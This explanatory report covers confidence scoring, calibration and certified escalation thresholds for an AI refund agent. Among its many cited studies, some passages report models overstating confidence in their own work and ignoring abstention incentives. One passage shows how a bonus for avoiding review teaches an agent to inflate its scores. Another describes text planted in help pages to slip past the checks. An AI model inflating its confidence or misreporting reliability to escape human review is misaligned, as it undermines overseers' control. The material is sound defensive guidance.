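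Suppose the shop has shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30, but the old page is still in the files the agent searches. If the search returns both versions, a system like Koomullil's can record that the sources both support and contradict the 60-day claim, and the gate can escalate the case. If the search returns only the old page, the quotation is genuine, the judge finds full support, the solver proves the refund is due, and BLIP identifies the sentence responsible, so none of these checks reveals the error. Koomullil therefore says that the certificates cannot catch errors that agree with a corrupted collection of documents.

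A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. The old refund period may also appear in an FAQ and a help article, both copied from the same page. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once, which is the right rule, but software can apply it only when it has a record of where each text came from.

Planted text is harder to deal with because its author can write it to pass the checks. Someone with access to the help pages could add "Sale goods qualify for a full refund on request", and the agent could quote it to every customer who asks. The guarantee from conformal calibration would not cover this because the labelled examples predate the change. The shop has to prevent it earlier, by limiting who can edit the policy, having a second employee approve each change, and removing old versions from the search index on the day they expire.

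## Where a confidence score comes from and how far it can be trusted

The refund agent's decision can be wrong even if the policy supports every sentence in its message. The agent may have misread the delivery record, or the customer's photo may show someone else's kettle. The confidence rule covers these errors because it concerns the whole decision. To apply it, the gate needs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the decision is right.

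### Five sources of a score

| Source | What it needs | Extra cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probability of each token the model writes | Almost none |
| A number the model states | A line in the prompt | A few output tokens |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several attempts at the same decision | One attempt per extra answer |
| A classifier on internal activity | The model's weights and labelled past runs | Almost none once trained |
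| A second model as judge | The decision and its evidence | At least one call |

If the agent ends each case with the word "refund" or "refuse", the software can read the probability the model gave to that word. In a longer answer, the token probabilities also reflect the choice between different ways of saying the same thing, so they are a weaker guide to whether the answer is right. Some providers do not disclose token probabilities. Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but it writes that number the same way as the rest of its text, and the number is not based on a record of how often the model has been right.

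Agreement is the share of attempts that reach the same decision. With eight attempts, seven matching answers give a score of 0.875, so only unanimous agreement would pass a 95% rule. If the agent misreads the same clause every time, it gets a perfect score for a wrong decision. With the long attachment from the earlier example, reading the case eight times would also cost $1.08 without caching, which is more than the whole budget.

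A classifier on internal activity is a small program trained on the numbers the network computes as the agent works. It learns which patterns preceded success in past runs, so the shop would need labelled runs. The shop would also need to host the model itself to have access to those numbers. A judge can be a different model or the same one with a new prompt. It evaluates the finished work, which may look convincing even when it is wrong.

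### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the agent gives 100 decisions a score of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, where perfect calibration would require 90. Researchers would describe this result with three measures:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups decisions by score, usually into ten equal ranges. It takes the gap between the average score and the share of right decisions in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here there is one group, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.
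- The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Lower is better.
- AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one 0.5. Here every score is the same, so it is 0.5.

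The table compares three ways of scoring the same 100 decisions.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong decisions passing a 0.95 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 to all | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 to the right ones, 0.96 to the wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.184 | 1 | 20 |

The scores in the bottom row rank the decisions perfectly but are badly calibrated, and all 20 errors pass the gate. A threshold of 0.97 would stop all of them. The scores in the middle row are perfectly calibrated, but the gate escalates all 100 cases because they all have the same score.

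With enough labelled cases, the shop can correct poor calibration by replacing each score with the accuracy of past decisions that received that score. Poor ranking is harder to fix, because a correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

In practice, some confidence scores separate successes from failures well but are poorly calibrated, and others are well calibrated but can't separate the two. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long research tasks and found that their final stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 but an ECE of 0.34. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on command-line tasks. After recalibration, its token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.006, but their AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. The agent solved 22.5% of the tasks, so giving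 every task a score of 0.225 would have done about as well.

Mammen and colleagues also tested classifiers on the internal activity of three small open-weights models doing three kinds of coding task. Their main classifier reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. They trained and tested a separate classifier for each model and kind of task, so a shop could not assume that a classifier trained on kettle refunds would work for furniture refunds.

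### Why training can reward guessing

A model may be better calibrated before its final training than after it. Learning to predict text tends to remove systematically wrong probabilities, because they increase training error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model long since superseded. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and less so afterwards.

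Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that confident errors persist largely because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can also teach a model to sound surer than it should.

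The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let t be the confidence at which answering should begin to pay, and k the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) · k

on average. This should be zero when p equals t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

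For t = 0.95, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. Answering breaks even at 95% and gains points on average above that, such as 0.4 points at 97%. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

This rule trains the choice between answering and abstaining. To train the score itself, developers can use the Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds it to the usual reward for right answers. If the true chance of success is p and the model states c, the expected Brier score is

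p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model can change only the second term, which is smallest when c = p, so it scores best by stating p. In the example above, stating 0.9 when the true rate is 0.8 raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.17.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used this kind of reward to train an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in a text-based game of household tasks. At each step, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. Training cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. Early in the task, how well its estimates ranked successes above failures improved much less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might recognise that cases with several parcels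 are risky, but fail to notice that it had misread a date in a simple one.

Hathidara also tested a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output. On recorded runs, it ranked outcomes at least as well as the trained confidence score in two of three environments. A team that buys or trains a confidence score should compare it with a formula like this first.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

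The clearest evidence of overconfidence in coding agents comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that often require changes to several files. One agent wrote the code, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the code would work. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

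| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The agents' estimates of success fell during the work and were high again once the patch was finished. They fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. After the work, AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made before any code was written did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences were within the margin of error. In one example, the agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand and 82% after seeing a plausible patch, which then failed. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

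Telling the judge to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the scores of right and wrong patches equally. Recalibrating that model's original scores instead reduced the ECE to 0.01 without extra calls. But it left the AUROC at 0.58, so the corrected scores would still be of little help in deciding which patches to trust.

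An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimate their own chance of success after every tool call while working on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked outcomes significantly better at the end than at the first step. The models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. All ten are now outdated. Claude's confidence rose in this study but fell in the other, perhaps because an agent judges its own unfinished work differently than an observer does.

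On research tasks, it is clearly best to ask an agent for its confidence at the end of the run. Li and colleagues had five open-weights models, all since superseded, answer 646 hard questions eight times each using web search. Halfway through, no score they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at completion. They attribute the jump to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs abandoned a line of search at least once, so an early score often applied to a plan that the agent later dropped. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes, the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78.

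Even the final scores would not be reliable enough for a strict rule. Flagging runs that finished with a score below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Since about 62% of all runs failed, these averages imply that roughly a third of the answers scored 0.9 or higher were wrong. The scores were more useful for deciding when to restart. Agents that restarted after a low final score solved more tasks than agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence dropped, in a similar number of steps.

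*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), the most recent of these studies, tested eight models on tasks for embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. The models also predicted more accurately as the work went on, but they remained overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.35 after the task. The refund agent should therefore give its score after it reaches a decision and before the payment service acts on it. The shop still has to check that score against its own cases.

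### Whether models act on their confidence

The shop could also tell the agent its threshold and let it decide when to escalate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a scoring rule like the one above. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and let the models abstain for zero points. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence implied that answering would lose points on average. Adding an instruction to use that confidence made almost no difference.

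Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model by discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models, but every average stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The software applied the rule correctly, but the models' stated confidence was too high. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

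Other experiments show that confidence does influence behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, although it had learned nothing new. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

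When they gave GPT-4o, another superseded model, a threshold in the prompt, it followed it only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below that, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt hardly affected Gemma until the researchers reworded it. Their prompts offered abstention as a numbered option, and one included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", which may explain why these models abstained so much more than those tested by Wang and colleagues. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, models' choices of which paid tasks to accept were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. A prompt can therefore make an agent more or less cautious, but it can't set a 95% threshold, so the gate should compare the confidence score with the threshold.

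A model's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The ratings' AUROC for correctness was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted the later choice better than correctness. If the shop asks the agent for a score and then asks whether to go ahead, the second answer adds little information.

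Token probabilities did better than stated confidence in that experiment but worse in the research tasks of Li and colleagues. The type of answer probably explains much of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, one token is the whole answer, while a research agent's output contains thousands of tokens that have little to do with whether its conclusion is right. A refund agent that ends with a single word is somewhere in between, so the shop should test both measures.

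### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with a false premise and others with an essential fact missing. It compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with versions that lacked the reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and giving them more room to reason generally reduced abstention further. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

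Both models are old, but later work has found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and traced the reasoning models' weakness at abstaining to their reasoning training. The models often identified the missing information early but kept reasoning. Rewarding them for shorter reasoning improved abstention. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), prompting for more thought helped the smallest models slightly but made the larger ones, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, worse at abstaining.

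The training reward seems to cause the problem, since adding calibration to it improves the scores. For the refund agent, the shop can avoid part of the problem with ordinary software. If the delivery date or the proof of damage is missing from the record, the gate can escalate the case without asking the model for a confidence score.

### How wording and incentives shift the score

A stated score is text that depends on other text, so someone who controls part of the prompt can influence it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered wording or an added string of tokens could substantially lower a model's stated confidence. An attacker could use this to send every refund case to an employee. A fraudster would want to raise the score instead, for example with a letter that makes a false claim look thoroughly documented. A score can also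 rise this way without a deliberate attack, as the judge's did when it went from 45% to 82% after reading a plausible but faulty patch.

The shop can also shift the scores by accident by changing the prompt. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's scores by 11 to 12 points without making them better at separating right from wrong patches. A threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another, so the shop needs to check calibration again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

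Training can inflate scores more systematically. Suppose a developer rewards honest scores with the Brier rule but adds a bonus for each case the agent closes without an employee. If a decision has an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.95 instead of 0.80 lowers the agent's score by 0.15² = 0.0225 points on average. Any larger bonus makes the inflated number the better choice. At a 50% chance, the average loss is 0.45² = 0.2025 points, so a bonus of 0.25 points would teach the agent to state 0.95 for decisions that are right only half the time.

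Retries have a similar effect without any training. If a wrong decision has a 10% chance of getting a passing score on each try, allowing five tries raises the chance that it passes to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The gate should use only the first score, or treat each retry as a new decision with its own record of errors.

Keeping the threshold out of the agent's prompt also helps. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o the threshold before it answered, the probabilities it gave to the possible answers already reflected its decision to answer or abstain. Probabilities collected beforehand, without any mention of a threshold, remained separate evidence. The shop can get its score in a call that mentions neither the 95% rule nor what happens to cases that fail it, then have the gate compare the score with the threshold. An agent under training could still learn the threshold from its rewards,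 so the shop also needs outcomes that the agent cannot influence, such as the results of an employee's audit of randomly chosen refunds.

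## Setting the confidence level above which an agent acts alone

Once the shop has a confidence score, it must decide how high the score has to be for the agent to act without an employee. This threshold depends on the costs of making a wrong decision and of asking an employee.

### Working out the threshold from costs

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to review a case, which costs the shop $5. A wrong decision costs it $100 on average, counting the money, the complaint and the occasional lost customer. If a decision has probability p of being right, letting the agent act costs (1 − p) × $100 on average, while asking costs $5 whatever p is. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when p is above 0.95. In general,

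threshold = 1 − (cost of escalation / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises the expected cost when the scores are perfectly calibrated. In their model, the person's decision is correct by definition, but real employees make mistakes.

The threshold rises with the cost of an error. A $20 error justifies a threshold of 0.75, and a $500 error justifies 0.99. Wrongly refusing a refund may not cost the same as wrongly paying one, so the shop could reasonably use a separate threshold for each decision.

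Biased scores shift the effective threshold without anyone noticing. If every score is 0.05 too high, a decision with a true 90% chance of being right scores 0.95 and passes. The expected cost of acting on it is $10, while asking would cost $5. If every score is 0.05 too low, a decision that is 99% likely to be right scores 0.94, so the agent escalates it and the shop pays $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1.

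### The thresholds models use by themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the confidence level above which language models act alone when nobody sets one. They tested eight models on five datasets of recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the outcome, received its prediction back, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

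Varying this accuracy let them estimate the level at which each model escalates half of its cases. They call this level the model's implicit threshold and calculated it from four of the datasets. The fifth consists of ethical dilemmas, where the models escalated at least 68% of the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
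| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. The prompts for this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. The spread between them is still a problem for the shop, because if it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and left the decision to escalate to the model, the agent would go from asking about most cases to deciding most of them alone.

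When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model overestimated its accuracy. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but for individual types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

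They then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best confidence threshold 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

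Fine-tuning did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including cases from a dataset it had not seen in training.

However, the model had learned to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own reliability. When the prompt no longer gave the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four, where the decision depends on the exact figure. A refund agent won't have its accuracy in the prompt unless the shop measures it.

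### Certifying a threshold on past decisions

To measure the agent's reliability, the shop can run it on past cases that it was not tuned on and have employees decide the same cases without seeing its answers. The shop then counts the agent's errors among the cases where its confidence score was high enough for it to act alone. The agent's coverage is the share of cases it may decide alone.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn such a count into a guarantee. Suppose the true error rate among accepted cases were 5%. The chance of finding no errors in n independent cases would then be 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for n = 59. If the shop checks 59 accepted cases and finds no errors, it can therefore claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed for other targets follows from

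n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

For an error rate below 1%, that gives 299 cases. Each error the shop finds raises the requirement.

| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for "below 5%" | Accepted cases needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Only accepted cases count, so an agent that accepts 60% of its cases needs about 100 labelled cases to produce 59 accepted ones. A good agent can also fail a small test. With a true error rate of 3%, it has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error, and even with a rate of 1%, the chance is 55%. A team that wants to certify a good but imperfect agent should plan for several hundred cases.

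The calculation holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If the shop tries 20 thresholds and keeps whichever looks best, it has 20 chances to certify a bad one by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false certificate by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each needs 117 accepted cases without an error instead of 59.

Fixed-sequence testing usually wastes less statistical power. The shop fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, normally from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first one that fails. The table shows an invented audit of 300 cases with a target error rate of 5%.

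| Threshold | Cases accepted | Errors | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 1.7% | Certified |
| 0.97 | 140 | 1 | 0.6% | Certified |
| 0.95 | 170 | 3 | 2.7% | Certified |
| 0.93 | 200 | 6 | 12.4% | Fails, testing stops |
| 0.90 | 240 | 6 | 4.2% | Not tested |

The shop may use any of the three certified thresholds, and 0.95 gives the highest coverage, at 57%. The threshold 0.90 would have passed on its own, but the shop may not use it because the sequence ended before reaching it. Under the Bonferroni correction, a row would need a chance below 1% to pass, so only 0.97 would pass, with 47% coverage.

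A certified error rate is an average over all accepted cases, while the cost rule applies to each case separately. Suppose the agent accepts 80 cases that are 99% likely to be right and 20 that are 79% likely. The average error rate is 5%, but each of the 20 doubtful cases has an expected error cost of $21, compared with $5 for asking. The shop should therefore check the cases just above the threshold separately. In the audit, the 30 cases between 0.95 and 0.97 contain two errors, which cost an average of $6.67 per case. This suggests that 0.97 might be a better threshold, although 30 cases are too few to be sure.

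### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalises the conformal method for filtering claims. It bounds the expected loss, averaged over the sets of examples the shop might have drawn, whereas *Learn then Test* limits the chance that the shop's own set misleads it. The original version of conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter.

The error rate among accepted cases, however, can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the audit, it is 2.5% at a threshold of 0.90 and 3% at 0.93, because the stricter rule drops 40 right decisions and no wrong ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly when this happens, and derives a replacement that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one example is added or removed. If the threshold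 typically moves past one case in 300, a 5% target becomes a guarantee of about 5.6%.

The shop could avoid the problem by counting the agent's errors as a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. That share can only fall as the threshold rises. But limiting that share is a much weaker guarantee, because an agent that escalates 90% of its cases and gets half of the rest wrong would still meet a 5% target.

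No method can certify a good error rate without enough escalation. If the agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the target is α, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time has to escalate at least 10.5% to reach 5%, and only a score that ranks every error below every right decision gets by with so little. In Kotte's tests of six open-weights models, the best of three methods certified a threshold at strict targets in only 80 of 716 configurations. Often the models' basic error rates were far above the target.

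### When a certificate stops being valid

The guarantees above assume that new cases resemble the audited ones. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not fix these failures, though it helped a lot when the cases changed gradually. For the shop, a big sale or a new supplier could change the cases abruptly.

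The cases also have to be independent. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether other agents completed their tasks. Their data contained many attempts at the same few tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On one set of 32 web tasks, the standard calculation certified that a judge could decide 98% of the attempts with an error rate below 20%. When they redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the certificate allowed this in only 5%.

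Similar refund cases overlap in the same way. Suppose the 300 audited cases come from 30 faulty batches of ten customers each, and the agent's errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent cases, too few for a 5% certificate even if the agent made no errors.

Gan and colleagues found that such corrections certified almost nothing on their data. Their own method resamples whole tasks many times and accepts a threshold only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all the samples. In simulations with known error rates, it wrongly certified a threshold at most 1% of the time. Because the method is approximate, they also checked every threshold on tasks they had not used to set it.

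A third problem is that, once the agent is at work, the shop may learn the right answer only when an employee reviews a case, so it learns nothing about the cases the agent decides alone. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe how this can lock in a mistake. If early results make decisions scored 0.95 look better than they are, the software accepts them all, and no further reviews of such decisions correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps escalating cases at a given score until it has enough evidence to stop.

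The random audits from the previous section would fill the gap if they covered both the refunds and the refusals that the agent decided alone. At $5 per decision, auditing 59 decisions a month costs $295, and auditing 299 costs $1,495. Complaints can't replace these audits, because a customer who wrongly receives $64 has little reason to write in.

Repeating the test every month creates many chances for a lucky result, just as trying many thresholds does. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) deals with this by treating the test as a bet. In a simplified version, the software starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each accepted decision that the error rate is below 5%. A right decision multiplies the balance by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If the true error rate were 5%, the balance would stay the same on average, and the chance of it ever reaching $20 would be at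 most 5%. The shop can therefore check at any time and certify the threshold once the balance reaches $20. That takes at least 122 right decisions, compared with 59 for a single test at a fixed time.

The full method also remains valid when the model changes between decisions, unlike ordinary certificates. But it requires a program that checks every output immediately. Such a program can be written for arithmetic or for the dosage rules in the hospital example, but no program can determine on the same day whether a refund from the shop was right.

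### What 251 good decisions can show

REFLEX, an agent design from September 2026, uses a fast model called Jev to choose each step from a fixed list and attach a confidence score (Wu and Lim, 2026, *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*). If the score is below the threshold, or if the step requires writing text, the agent hands over to a stronger language model rather than to a person. Wu and Lim ran the same 100 simulated tasks at five thresholds.

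| Threshold | Decisions Jev made alone | Invalid decisions among these | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.40% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 0.45% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 51.4% | 0.49% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 46.8% | 0% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 43.9% | 0% | 88% |

At a threshold of 0.5, 250 of Jev's 251 decisions were valid, and the agent recovered from the invalid one. If the decisions were independent, this would support an error rate below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 100 tasks, and decisions within a task are likely to go right or wrong together, so counting whole tasks is safer. All 65 tasks that Jev handled without help succeeded, which supports a failure rate below 4.5% for tasks of that kind. If Wu and Lim picked 0.5 because it did best of the five thresholds, a Bonferroni correction raises the 4.5% limit to 6.8%.

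Raising the threshold did not make the agent more successful. The strong model completed only 88% of the tasks when it worked alone, so escalating more decisions to it lowered the agent's success rate to that level. Escalation improves results only when the recipient decides the case better than the agent would have.

A separate test showed a weakness that was mostly hidden in the 100 tasks: Jev often misjudged whether to call a function. It was right in only 52 of 100 such cases, although it was right 98.4% of the time when choosing which of several functions to call. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.5 would not have stopped a typical one. The refund agent would make the equivalent mistake if it chose the correct refund amount for a case that did not yet contain enough evidence to pay anything.

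The options available to an agent also affect how harmful its errors are. In another experiment, Wu and Lim gave Jev one tempting wrong option, either looking something up or making a permanent change. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases (84.2% and 83.3%), but it made an irreversible error in 1.7% of decisions when the tempting option was a lookup and in 10.0% when it was a permanent change. Two agents with equal accuracy can therefore need different thresholds.

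### Runs with many steps

A confidence threshold that suits a single decision may be far too low for each step of a long task. If an agent takes twenty independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, all twenty are right in only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰).

| Steps | Runs with no error at 95% per step | Accuracy per step needed for 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 98.98% |
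| 10 | 60% | 99.49% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.74% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.90% |

The steps in a real run are rarely independent. Up to 95% of twenty-step runs could be free of errors if all the errors fell in the same few runs, but every run could contain one if they were spread out as widely as possible. Some errors also do no harm because the agent notices and corrects them, while others get worse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that every later step may build on an unverified assumption the agent makes at its second step.

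*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem in robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. It sets the threshold for asking an expert by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, because an uncertain movement can affect everything that follows. The refund shop can set its threshold the same way, using whole cases. Certifying 99.74% accuracy per step would take 1,169 independent steps without an error. Certifying 95% of twenty-step runs takes 59 complete runs, which contain 1,180 steps. Both tests need about the same amount of data, but the test on complete runs needs no assumption about how errors at different steps are related.

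Asking at every step would also interrupt employees too often. If each of twenty steps had a 5% chance of escalation, 64% of cases would reach an employee at least once. Most of the refund agent's steps only read information and can be repeated, so applying the confidence rule once, to the final decision, is enough.

### The people who receive the escalations

In the invented audit, a threshold of 0.95 sends 43% of cases to an employee. At 3,000 cases a month, that is 1,300 reviews, which take about 217 hours and cost $6,500. A threshold of 0.99 would raise this to 2,200 reviews, 367 hours and $11,000.

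These figures assume that every review is worth having. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take the person's decision as the right answer, and Saketos and colleagues likewise assume that experts never make mistakes. A tired employee with hundreds of cases may simply approve whatever the agent proposes. Suppose the employee catches only a share d of the agent's wrong decisions and never overturns a right one. Escalation then prevents fewer errors for the same $5, and the best threshold becomes

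1 − cost of escalation / (d × cost of an error)

If employees catch half of the errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If they approve everything, asking them wastes money at any threshold. Improving the reviews is usually better than lowering the threshold, which only saves the money spent on reviews that were not working.

The approval rate gives a first indication of how well employees review escalated cases. If an audit shows that the agent's proposal is right in 80 of every 100 escalated cases, careful employees should approve about 80. If they approve 98, they catch at most two of the 20 errors, so d is at most 10%. The shop can measure d more directly by occasionally adding a case with a known wrong proposal to the queue. It should repeat this over time, because people may get worse at catching errors as the agent takes over more of the work. Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the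 ironies of automation, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite, argues that automation erodes the skill and attention people need when it fails.

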